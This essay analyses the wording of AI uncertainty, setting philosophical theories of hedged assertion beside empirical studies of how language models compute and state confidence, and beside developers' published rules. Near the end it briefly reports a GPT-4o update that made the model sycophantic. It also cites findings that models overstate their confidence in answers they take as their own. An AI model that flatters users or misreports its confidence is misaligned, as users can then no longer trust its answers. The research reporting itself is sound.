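In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) argue that an unhedged claim conveys that the speaker knows it, and that a hedge weakens this. Their evidence is how certain sentences sound. "The bridge opened in 1874, I believe, but I don't know that it did" is fine. "The bridge opened in 1874, I believe; indeed, I know that it did" is odd, because someone who knows has no reason to hedge. "The bridge opened in 1874, but I don't know that it did" sounds almost contradictory.

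On this view, people who make a plain statement represent themselves as knowing it, and people who hedge represent themselves as in a weaker position, such as believing or guessing. The weaker the position, the less they are responsible for. Someone who says "1874" without knowing the date breaks a rule of assertion even if the date is right, but adding "I guess" avoids this. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* argues that hedging also changes which attitudes a listener is entitled to form. A reader who sees "1874" may believe it, while one who sees "a 30% chance" may form only a weak expectation.

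Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge is the right standard for assertion. Vollet argues in *Certainty and Assertion* for epistemic certainty, which he distinguishes from both knowledge and subjective certainty (how sure the speaker feels). "I'm not sure" most naturally denies subjective certainty, and a nervous student may know a date without feeling sure of it. So under either standard, listeners have to infer from a speaker's lack of confidence that the speaker's grounds are weak. This inference is usually safe with people, but with a chatbot its safety depends on whether the system produces "I'm not sure" when its answers are unreliable.

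"Guess" describes the bridge answer better than "belief" does. *The Italian epistemic marker mi sa* (Riccioni, Zuczkowski and colleagues, 2022) analyses "I believe" as conveying that a claim is more likely to be true than false, and "I don't know whether" as leaving both possibilities equally open. Italian speakers who answered the study's questionnaire rated the Italian for "I don't know whether" as much more uncertain than the Italian for "I believe". At 30%, 1874 is probably wrong, so "I believe it was 1874" would overstate its likelihood. It can still be the best guess, because dozens of other years may share the remaining 70%.

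Benton and van Elswyk consider treating guesses and other hedged claims as separate kinds of speech act rather than weak assertions. This would explain why an honest guess breaks no rule, but it might require a separate kind of act for every degree of confidence. If hedged claims are assertions under a looser rule, it is hard to explain why anyone would hedge.

A hedge doesn't have to mention the speaker. Benton and van Elswyk class "there's a chance" as a hedge alongside "I think". In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk shows that speakers can also hedge by describing somebody else's state of mind. If someone asks which houseplant wilted, "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" is a weaker answer than "The monstera wilted". A chatbot could likewise answer "A local newspaper gives 1874" and weaken its claim without attributing doubt to itself.

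Whether a phrase hedges depends on the question it answers. Van Elswyk tests this by putting "I don't know" in front of the answer. If someone asks "Which plant wilted?", it is natural to reply "I don't know. But it is likely that the monstera wilted." The same reply sounds wrong after "Is it likely that the monstera wilted?", because the speaker says they don't know the answer and then gives it in full.

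The same applies to the bridge example. "There is a 30% chance it was 1874" is a weak answer about the date when someone asks "When did it open?", but a full-strength answer about a probability when they ask "How likely is 1874?", and the speaker is then responsible for the 30% figure.

### What "there is a 30% chance" describes

The sentence about the bridge can't be describing an objective chance, like the chance that a coin will land heads, though that is the simplest reading. The objective chance that an old bridge opened in 1874 is already either 0 or 1, so on this reading "there is a 30% chance" would be false whatever the date. Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, discusses a similar case. Eric has noted his son Liem's shirt on 800 days and seen green on 500 of them. Before seeing Liem today, Eric has a credence of 0.625 that he is wearing green,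 but he also knows that the objective chance is already either 0 or 1.

Even young children seem to treat settled outcomes differently from open ones. Fox and Ülkümen's 2011 chapter describes an experiment in which children aged four to six predicted whether a block from a bag would be orange or green by placing trays under coloured doors. Before the draw, most children put one tray under each door. When the experimenter had drawn a block but kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one door, apparently making their best guess.

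On a more charitable reading, the sentence describes how strongly some body of information supports 1874. Contextualists hold that the context determines whose information counts. Their best argument is that people with different information can then give different figures without contradicting each other. For example, a chatbot without access to the town archive might give 1874 a 30% probability, while an archivist might give it 90%. Contextualism also explains why speakers can name the information they are relying on, as in "Given what the neighbour knows, the monstera probably wilted". On this view, probability statements are true or false in the ordinary way.

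Moss sets out the main objection, which concerns people who overhear such statements. Suppose Eric says that Liem is probably wearing green, and someone who has just seen Liem in red overhears him. This person can reply that it's false that Liem is probably wearing green. If Eric was describing only his own evidence, his statement was true and the reply makes no sense. If he was also describing the other person's evidence, he had no right to make the statement. A user who has seen "1881" carved on the bridge could object to a chatbot's answer in the same way.

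A contextualist might say that the reply "That's false" is about Liem's shirt, not the probability. In Benton and van Elswyk's example of such a reply, someone asks who left a party and hears "Jane probably left". The reply "That's false. Only Jack left" disputes whether Jane left. But this reading doesn't fit Moss's example, because the person who overhears Eric explicitly denies that Liem is *probably* wearing green.

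Expressivists think that "there is a 30% chance" expresses a credence without describing anyone's credence or evidence. In Seth Yalcin's argument, which Moss recounts, "Suppose the murderer is not John and it might be John" sounds incoherent, but "Suppose the murderer is not John, but for all I know it is" is fine. If "it might be John" described the speaker's information, both should be fine. The argument also applies to the bridge, since "Suppose it opened in 1881 and there is a 30% chance it opened in 1874" sounds just as bad. On Yalcin's account, someone who says "it might be John" expresses a state of information that leaves open that John is the murderer, without describing that state.

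Moss's main objection to Yalcin is that, in his original theory, stacking words like "probably" and "possible" adds nothing. Yet "It is probably the case that Bob is a possible hire" is weaker than "Bob is a possible hire", which suggests that the speaker knows Bob is in the running. Yalcin later allowed that listeners may tacitly switch to different information when interpreting the inner word, but Moss finds it hard to tell what this means. People do express layered doubts, as in an example from Fox and Ülkümen's 2017 comment: "I'm pretty sure there is a high probability of rain today." This could convey some doubt about one's own forecast.

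Eric Swanson treats probability statements as constraints on credences. On his view, someone who says "There is a 30% chance it was 1874" is in effect telling listeners to give 1874 a credence of 0.3. This account also works for questions such as "Which plant probably wilted?", where "probably" can't be weakening an assertion because a question doesn't assert anything. The main difficulty is that people call probability statements true or false. A constraint resembles advice, which people can follow or ignore but wouldn't normally call true.

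Moss proposes that the content of such a sentence is a set of probability measures, which are functions that assign a number from 0 to 1 to every possibility. For the bridge, this set contains every measure that gives 1874 a probability of 0.3. The best argument for her theory is how well it explains sentences that put one uncertainty word inside another. Madeleine has seen her friend Liem's shirt on only eight days, and it was green on five of them, so her credence that he is wearing green is 0.625, the same as Eric's. Yet Eric, who has more evidence, can say that Liem is "definitely likely" to be wearing green, while Madeleine should say only that it "might be probable". The outer word, "definitely" or "might", reflects how much evidence the speaker has, which the number alone does not. A chatbot's "30%" doesn't show this either, since it could be based on thousands of checked answers or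 on ten.

Moss's theory departs sharply from standard theories of meaning, in which a sentence divides the ways the world could be into those that make it true and those that make it false. It also implies that some classically valid forms of argument fail when they contain words like "probably". Moss concedes that her theory isn't conservative but argues that it explains enough to justify these departures.

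Contextualism is the most convenient of these views for a developer who wants to avoid implying that a system has a mind. A weather archive can support a 30% probability of rain without having beliefs, and so can the data a language model learned from. But if expressivism is right, "there is a 30% chance" expresses a credence, so the impersonal wording still suggests that the speaker has one.

### Moore's paradox and the missing "I"

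A sentence with impersonal grammar can still express the speaker's own belief. The Italian phrase "mi sa" literally means "to me it knows", with a third-person verb, but Riccioni and colleagues found that Italian speakers treat it as a synonym of "I believe". Unlike "mi sa", "there is a 30% chance" has no word for the speaker, so any information it conveys about the speaker must come from the act of asserting it.

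G. E. Moore observed that it is absurd to say "It's raining but I don't believe it." Both halves can be true at once, for instance when it is raining and the speaker thinks it's dry. Someone else could say "It's raining but she doesn't believe it" without absurdity, and the speaker could say "Suppose it's raining but I don't believe it." The problem arises only when speakers assert the sentence about themselves. The usual explanation is that asserting "It's raining" conveys that the speaker believes it, and the second half contradicts this.

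The same test works for impersonal hedges. If a sentence conveys something about the speaker's own view, adding the opposite view should sound absurd.

- "There is a 30% chance it was 1874, but I'm almost certain it was" sounds absurd.
- "It's unclear when the bridge opened, but I know it was 1874" sounds odd at first. It makes sense if the speaker is an archivist with unpublished records, because the date could be unclear to everyone else.
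- "This system's answers to questions like this one have been right 30% of the time, but this one is almost certainly right" sounds fine.

"There is a 30% chance" therefore conveys the speaker's own view even without "I". The track-record statement conveys only the speaker's belief about past answers, not a credence about the bridge.

But a speaker can convey a belief without representing herself. On Freitag's account, someone who says "It's raining" expresses a belief about the weather and doesn't have to be thinking about herself. Similarly, "There is a 30% chance" may imply that the system has an inner state, such as a credence, without implying that it has a self-representation. If "I'm 30% sure" also expresses a credence rather than reporting one, the same is true of it, despite the "I". It implies self-representation only when it is a report, since a speaker has to represent her own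 state to report it.

### Whether a language model asserts anything

Moore's paradox depends on assertion, and one could argue that a language model never asserts anything. Passengers learn their platform from a departure board that shows "Platform 4", but the board doesn't assert anything. If anyone does, it is the railway company. The same may be true of a chatbot's answer about a bridge.

Whether this reply works depends on what assertion requires. In commitment-based theories, people who assert something commit themselves to it, for example by becoming obliged to defend it with evidence. A chatbot can produce reasons for 1874 when a user challenges it, but it may defend 1881 in the next conversation, and it isn't clear that anyone could hold it to either date. Benton and van Elswyk doubt that these theories can explain hedging, because the theories treat what an assertion conveys about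 the speaker's knowledge as only a side effect. Their own approach instead requires that the speaker can represent itself as knowing and be responsible for misrepresenting this.

Lacking beliefs may not prevent a chatbot from asserting things. Freitag follows John Searle in holding that a speaker can express a belief without having it, as liars do. Someone who thinks that chatbots don't assert things therefore has to show that they don't perform speech acts at all.

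If the reply succeeds, "There is a 30% chance" no longer conveys that the system has a credence, but "I'm not sure" doesn't report or express the system's doubt either. The reply therefore gives developers no reason to prefer impersonal phrasing based on what the system itself conveys, though readers might still interpret the two phrasings differently.

Something like Moore's clash may also occur without assertion. If a departure board showed "Platform 4" above the words "This board has no information about platforms", passengers wouldn't know what to do. People use the board as a source of information, and the second line undermines the first, even though the board has no beliefs to contradict. A chatbot that gave 1874 a probability of 30% and then called it almost certain would be useless for the same reason.

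### Doubt in the wrong place

First-person wording may attribute too much to the system, and impersonal wording too much to the world. "It's unclear, but 1874" doesn't specify to whom the date is unclear. Readers may well assume it is unclear to people in general, since speakers tend to use "it is uncertain" for things nobody can know, and some of Kim and colleagues' participants took impersonal hedges to mean that the evidence was conflicting. Readers may also assume that a system trained on so much text would know the date if anyone did.

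Three possible situations show when each wording misleads:

- The town archive holds the date and historians agree on it, but the system doesn't have it. "I'm not sure" is appropriate, while "It's unclear" wrongly suggests that historians don't know.
- A fire destroyed the records and historians disagree. "It's unclear" is appropriate, while "I'm not sure" may suggest that a better source would settle the matter.
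- Builders are still working on the bridge, and the user asks whether it will open next year. "There is a 30% chance" is appropriate, because the outcome depends partly on things like the weather.

In the archive case, a student who reads "It's unclear" might wrongly write that the date is lost, when the system only lacked the information. Readers may also take "There is a 30% chance" for an accepted estimate, because it tends to sound more objective than first-person wording.

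The mistake could also make people less likely to check the answer. In their 2011 chapter, Fox and Ülkümen argue that people can reduce epistemic uncertainty by looking for more information, but can only manage aleatory uncertainty by working out how often each outcome occurs. If a phrase makes a missing fact sound like a matter of chance, readers may see less point in looking it up.

Adding "to this system" after "unclear" would prevent the misunderstanding, but the sentence would no longer be impersonal.

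### Truth conditions of the five wordings

The table gives the main readings of each wording. For the two answers with "but 1874", it covers only the hedge, because the date is right or wrong regardless of the hedge.

| Wording | What makes it true | What it may wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but 1874" | As a report: the system lacks sureness about the date. As a mere weakening of the claim: nothing separate from the date | That the system has considered the matter and feels doubt, or that a better source would know |
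| "It's unclear, but 1874" | The information available to the relevant people doesn't settle the date | That historians don't know the date |
| "I'm 30% sure it was 1874" | As a report: the system has a degree of sureness of 30%. As an expression: no fact about the system | That the system has beliefs and can observe how strong they are |
| "There is a 30% chance it was 1874" | For contextualists: the relevant information supports 1874 to a degree of 0.3. For expressivists: no ordinary fact, though 0.3 can be a better or worse credence to have | That the date is a matter of chance, or that experts agree on the figure |
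| Track-record statement | 30% of the system's past answers to similar questions were right | That this answer is as reliable as the average one |

The track-record statement is the easiest to verify, because anyone with the past answers and the correct dates can count how many were right. But it makes a different claim from a statement of credence. Fox and Ülkümen describe several studies in which people were overconfident about individual answers to general knowledge questions, yet underestimated how many they had got right overall. People seem to judge a single answer differently from a whole set, so a figure for one may not apply to the other.

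The statement also depends on which questions count as "like this one". Suppose a system has answered 100 questions about bridges and got 30 right. It got 21 of the 25 questions about famous bridges right (84%), but only 9 of the 75 about obscure ones (12%). For an obscure bridge, "30%" would accurately describe the system's record on bridges in general but would be much too high for this answer.

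## Whether the wording matches how the confidence was computed

If "I'm not sure" is read as a report, it is a claim about the system's inner state, and whether that claim is true depends on what produced the words. An AI system can produce a hedge or a percentage in at least five ways, and the wording may be the same whichever one its developers used.

The battery reading on the laptop from the start of the report represents the charge because it changes with the charge and the laptop uses the reading. By the same standard, an AI system represents its own uncertainty if some internal state varies with how reliable its answer is and the system uses that state, whether or not it feels doubt.

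### A hedge copied from training text

People often hedge when they write, so a language model may produce "I'm not sure" just because the phrase tends to follow similar questions in its training text.

Zhou and colleagues reported signs of such imitation in *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023). They ended trivia prompts with phrases like "I'm certain it's" and let a model complete the answer. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was right less often after phrases that strengthen a claim (40%) than after phrases that weaken it (47%). GPT-4 showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

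The researchers then searched a popular training dataset and found that, on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. A hedge could therefore improve the completion because it resembles the start of an answer, without reflecting any uncertainty. But the researchers wrote the hedges themselves, so the experiment shows how hedges affect answers, not why a model produces its own.

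Learning hedges by imitation also doesn't rule out self-monitoring. Children learn the words "I'm not sure" from other people and can still use them when they are unsure. But if nothing connected to an answer's reliability triggers the phrase, it is right or wrong by luck, like a card reading "20°C" taped over a thermometer. Replacing it with "It's unclear" or any other hedge wouldn't help, because the system would have no basis for that claim either.

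### The probability of the answer's tokens

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. If it splits the bridge's date into "18" and "74", it might give "18" a probability of 0.6 and then "74" a probability of 0.5. The probability of "1874" is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which a developer could display as 30%.

Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long answers, so some researchers average over the tokens instead. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, average the logarithms of the token probabilities. For a two-token answer whose probabilities multiply to 0.3, this amounts to taking the square root of 0.3, so the answer would get about 55% instead of 30%.

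Both figures measure how likely the model is to produce a piece of text. If many web pages repeated a misprint, the model could give the wrong year a high probability. An accurate wording is therefore something like "The model gave '1874' a probability of 30%." "There is a 30% chance it was 1874" is justified only if someone has checked that such figures are well calibrated.

A token probability is like a laptop battery's charge, which exists whether or not anything measures it, and the software that reads and displays the probability is like the battery gauge. So when confidence is computed this way, the model alone doesn't represent its own uncertainty, though the product as a whole may, in the limited sense that a laptop represents its own charge. "I'm 30% sure" blurs the distinction between model and product because readers may take "I" to mean the model.

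Calibration also depends on training. Developers usually train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six openly available models before and after instruction training. The training made the models 3.7 points more accurate on multiple-choice questions but raised their expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format raised the error by another 2.7 points.

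Token probabilities can also measure a model's confidence in a finished answer. Software gives the model its own answer, prompts it to say whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of the word "True". Kadavath and colleagues used this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that they found higher confidence for correct answers, but that this self-assessment was imperfect. Passing such a test doesn't require self-representation, since a model could evaluate an answer from another source in the same way.

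### Agreement among repeated answers

Developers can also have the model answer the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If three answers are 1874, two are 1881 and the other five are all different, 1874 is the most common answer and gets a confidence of 30%.

When a model answers the same question ten times, a separate program counts the answers to measure how much they vary. The model never has that count, because each attempt runs without access to the others. If three attempts gave 1874, the accurate wording is "Three of ten attempts gave 1874." "I'm 30% sure" attributes to the model a level of confidence that may not have existed in any single attempt. "There is a 30% chance it was 1874" treats agreement between attempts as the probability of being right, but a model that has learned a misprint could give the wrong year all ten times.

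Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate. If the model's long-run rate of answering 1874 were 30%, the standard error over ten attempts would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14 percentage points.

If training could make a model state this figure in a single attempt, the model might come to represent its own tendency to vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an effort to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in this way. The paper's subtitle is "A Pre-Registered Negative Result and Post-Hoc Rescue", meaning that the planned test failed and the researchers got a better result only with an approach they hadn't planned.

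### An outside model fitted to past errors

A developer can also train a second, smaller model to predict the language model's mistakes without changing the language model. Xia and colleagues tested one that takes only the question and the answer as input, with no access to the language model's internal states. It learns from past answers, each marked right or wrong.

They compared it with other methods across 11 language models. Calibration errors in the table are in percentage points. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Natural Questions and TriviaQA are sets of factual questions.

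| Source of the confidence | Calibration error: Natural Questions / TriviaQA | Discrimination: Natural Questions / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged token probability | 40 / 28 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| Probability of "True" | 35 / 27 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| Classifier reading the model's state after the question | 20 / 10 | 0.64 / 0.64 |
| Outside model | 6 / 7 | 0.66 / 0.60 |
| Confidence stated when asked | 55 / 37 | 0.60 / 0.60 |

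The outside model was the best calibrated of these five, but token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues use a simulation to show that good calibration doesn't guarantee this ability. When half of all answers are right, an estimator that always outputs 50% has a calibration error of zero, yet it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

The outside model's estimate is based on which kinds of questions the language model tends to get wrong, and the language model doesn't have that information. "I'm 30% sure" would therefore attribute the outside model's estimate to the language model. A track-record statement fits better, as long as "questions like this one" matches the way the outside model groups questions.

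The classifier in the third row, which also goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, is an intermediate case. It reads the language model's internal state after the question but before any answer, and predicts whether the answer will be right. That state must therefore already contain information about likely success, though the language model may not use it. The classifier would also give the same figure whether the answer is 1874 or 1881, so the figure describes how well the system handles the question rather than how good a particular answer is.

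### A confidence the model states when asked

A chatbot asked for its confidence produces "30%" as text, the same way it produces the rest of its answer, so it could be imitating people when it gives the figure too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that models mostly state figures between 80% and 100%, and mostly in multiples of five.

Stated confidence was the worst method in the table, but it isn't the worst for every model. For GPT-4o, Xia and colleagues found almost the same calibration error for stated confidence (25.8 points) as for token probability (26.4). In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

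In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for an internal state behind the confidence figure a model states. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a larger model in the same family. They gave it a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence.

A language model's state at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so its state at the line break can't depend on the request. If Gemma worked out its confidence only when asked, changing its state at the line break should hardly affect the rating. The researchers tested this in several ways:

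- They added a pattern typical of high-confidence or low-confidence answers to the state at the line break, which raised or lowered the rating. Adding it one token later had no effect.
- They replaced the state at the line break after a high-confidence answer with the state from a low-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.
- They stopped the model from drawing on the question and answer at the point where it produced the rating. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Stopping it from drawing on the line break changed up to 21%.

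The rating therefore seems to depend largely on a state that forms at the line break just after the answer, before anyone asks for a rating. This state is more than a copy of the token probabilities. It explained 38% of the variation in ratings, while six measures derived from those probabilities together explained 10%.

This is the best evidence that "I'm 30% sure" can be based on a model's internal state. The model used that state to produce its ratings, which separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination score of 0.71, so it roughly meets the laptop standard. But Kumaran and colleagues interpret the state as representing how well the answer fits the question, so it may not represent the system as the one in doubt. They leave open whether the process counts as introspection in a stronger sense. Their interventions had only partial effects, and they studied three models,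 all small enough for researchers to examine their internals.

### Confidence as readiness to answer

A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 3, answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know."

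The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an average difference of 0.16 in discrimination score. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier using the model's state just after the answer scored 0.94 at predicting the later choice but only 0.66 at predicting correctness.

The gap could be a statistical artefact. If a model withholds every answer it rates below a certain level, its ratings will predict its choices almost perfectly, however poorly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice (a median score of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This check is reliable only to the extent that token probabilities capture the evidence for an answer. They capture it poorly in models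 that write out their reasoning first, where the ratings predicted correctness better in four of seven comparisons.

If Kumaran is right, a stated "30%" mainly shows how ready the system is to give the answer. "There is a 30% chance it was 1874" would then be less accurate than "I'm 30% sure", because it presents a fact about the system as a fact about the bridge. Even "I'm 30% sure" would mislead readers who took it as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

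The confidence figure also depends on whether the answer appears to be the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models identical answers, either in the model's own turn of a conversation or in the user's. When the answers appeared in the model's turn, confidence averaged 18 points higher as a percentage and 27 points higher on a scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11 and 22 points.

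The researchers did this for all four options of each multiple-choice question. The model would have chosen at most one of them, so the increase can't come from remembering how it worked out the answer. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the four ratings added up to roughly 200% to 315%, depending on the method, even though only one option could be right.

A model can also contain useful information that doesn't affect its stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites earlier work in which classifiers reading internal states scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where the stated confidence was close to chance. In such a model, "I'm 30% sure" could be false even though a better-founded figure was available internally.

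### Whether models can introspect

A model might give a sensible confidence rating by judging its answer the way any outsider could. Philosophers often hold that introspection requires privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system needs privileged access to introspect. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require such access. They tested whether models could identify their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. One model wrote a sentence and then identified its temperature correctly.

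In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that anyone can guess the temperature from the text, since a higher temperature tends to produce stranger sentences. They found that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. On their definition, a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same or less computation.

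Other tests of privileged access have given conflicting results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models about their linguistic knowledge, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, each model's answers matched its own token probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

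In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal state and tested whether the model could report it. Some models from Anthropic, where Lindsey works, sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept. He calls this ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. They found that models couldn't reliably tell changes to their internal states from changes to their input text. The models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting which had changed. Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own internal states. Classifiers that saw only the input did equally well, so success on that test doesn't require privileged access to those states.

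A system could describe its own unreliability correctly without privileged access, so "I'm not sure" may still be true. Similarly, someone who listens to a recording of their own voice and concludes that they were nervous can be right, even though a stranger could reach the same conclusion. But the system would have no special authority on the subject, and "I" tends to suggest that it does, because people usually know better than others whether they are sure.

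### "How sure are you?" or "What is the probability?"

The wording of the question could matter as well as the wording of the answer. If models imitate people, "How sure are you?" might lead them to copy human confidence, while "What is the probability that this answer is correct?" might elicit something closer to a calculation. A fair test would ask the same models both questions about the same answers and compare the calibration errors. Existing experiments come close to this test but differ from it in important ways.

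Xia and colleagues used seven requests, including ones for the "probability", "confidence" and "certainty" that "your answer is correct". These requests vary the key word but keep "your", and the one for certainty also uses a different scale. Across all seven, the ratings for an answer had an average standard deviation of about 9 points out of 100, compared with about 1 point when they instead reworded the instruction to answer the question. Larger models were more consistent, but consistency doesn't show which wording produces the best-calibrated figures.

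In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet answered 100 questions under two wordings, one asking them to rate their confidence and the other to add a confidence score. The two sets of ratings had correlations between 0.84 and 0.88. Calibration could differ even with a perfect correlation, for example if one wording raised every rating by 10 points.

*I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini's calibration varied only slightly across four paraphrased prompts. The best kind of prompt may depend on the model. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) reports that very small models did better with simple prompts and large models did better with more complex ones.

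The experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues produced much bigger differences, but it changed both the wording of the request and the position of the answer. The request for a percentage referred to "your answer" when the answer was in the model's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's turn, so the effect of "your" can't be separated from the effect of position. Both requests also included "how confident are you", so neither was fully impersonal.

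A developer can word the request to the model differently from the message shown to the user. Software could prompt the model for a probability and display "I'm 30% sure", or prompt it to say how sure it is and display "30% probability".

### Why self-monitoring matters for sentience

According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Butlin, Long and colleagues, uses several scientific theories to list features that would make an AI system a stronger candidate for consciousness. One feature, taken from higher-order theories, is monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise.

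The state that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma is similar in some ways, but it concerns the quality of an answer, not perception. A higher-order theory would also require the state to represent the system itself, which it may not do. Other theories, such as recurrent processing theory, focus on feedback within perception and don't require self-monitoring. Evidence of a confidence state is therefore relevant to sentience only on some theories, and even on those it wouldn't be enough.

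Changing the wording of an output doesn't change how the confidence was computed. If software replaces "I'm 30% sure" with "There is a 30% chance" after the model has produced its answer, any monitoring has already happened. Likewise, adding "I'm not sure" to the output of a system without monitoring doesn't add monitoring to the system.

Telling the model to use impersonal wording could affect its internal states, because the instruction becomes part of the text it processes. Training changes the model itself. A developer who rewards "There is a 30% chance" and penalizes "I'm 30% sure" might change only the last steps, which turn an internal state into words. But the training could also weaken the model's monitoring of its internal states, or strengthen it if the developer also rewards accurate figures.

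Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same answers and percentages, one with each wording, and then repeating the line-break experiments on both. If replacing the state at the line break changed the stated percentage by the same amount in both copies, that would suggest the training had changed the phrasing but not this part of the monitoring.

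## How developers can word uncertainty, and what their rules say

Some AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and train the models with these documents in mind. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic has a constitution for its chatbot, Claude.

### OpenAI's rules on doubt

OpenAI released the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about".

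Read strictly, this value gives developers a reason to say that the system is the one in doubt. If a town archive holds the bridge's date but the system doesn't have it, "I'm not sure" and "This system isn't sure" both show the user what the model is uncertain about, while "It's unclear" hides it. The value doesn't favour the word "I". OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style guidance in the same update. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company argues that an answer's form should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. A user who dislikes answers beginning with "I" could presumably ask for different wording and still be told about the doubt.

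Older versions of the Model Spec were more specific. The first, from May 2024, suggested "I'm not sure" when the model has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when it has a guess that could well be wrong. It also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, whereas "Do not lie" had the stronger "user" level of authority. Guidelines are defaults that the context of a conversation can override. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, alongside others such as "staying within bounds". This treats a hedge as a safety measure, which can work whether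 or not it describes anything inside the model. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the October 2026 text with its predecessor and finds the two similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in hard cases. Deciding how to word a doubt can be a hard case, because a model that lacks the bridge's date may also lack information about whether historians have it.

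Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules and found gaps. One of its examples is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more inclined to flatter and agree with users (sycophancy), which the Spec discouraged.

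Commercial pressure can also work against hedging, because users notice a needless caveat immediately but may never find out that a missing one would have saved them from a mistake. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it advertised fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in the release notes. These changes could still be improvements, since a caveat on every answer is as uninformative as no caveats.

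### Rules on feelings and awareness

Developers can set separate rules for expressing doubt about facts and for claiming feelings or awareness. For example, they can allow a model to output "I'm not sure when the bridge opened" without also allowing "I'm nervous about getting this wrong".

In a forum post, Diacoumis welcomed a revision of OpenAI's Model Spec that encouraged the model to express uncertainty about its own consciousness instead of categorically denying it. Under such a rule, the model can answer "I'm not sure" to both "When did the bridge open?" and "Are you conscious?", but it shouldn't answer the second with a flat "I'm not conscious." The rule limits how confident the model can sound, but still lets it use the first person.

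In the "Claude's nature" section of its constitution, Anthropic acknowledges uncertainty about whether Claude has some form of consciousness or moral status, according to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*. This is Anthropic's own doubt, so it doesn't settle what Claude may claim about itself. Anthropic also asks Claude in the constitution to be calibrated about its confidence. For that instruction to make sense, Claude must have some level of confidence to convey, which is a much weaker assumption than consciousness. The confidence state that researchers found in Google's Gemma model would be enough.

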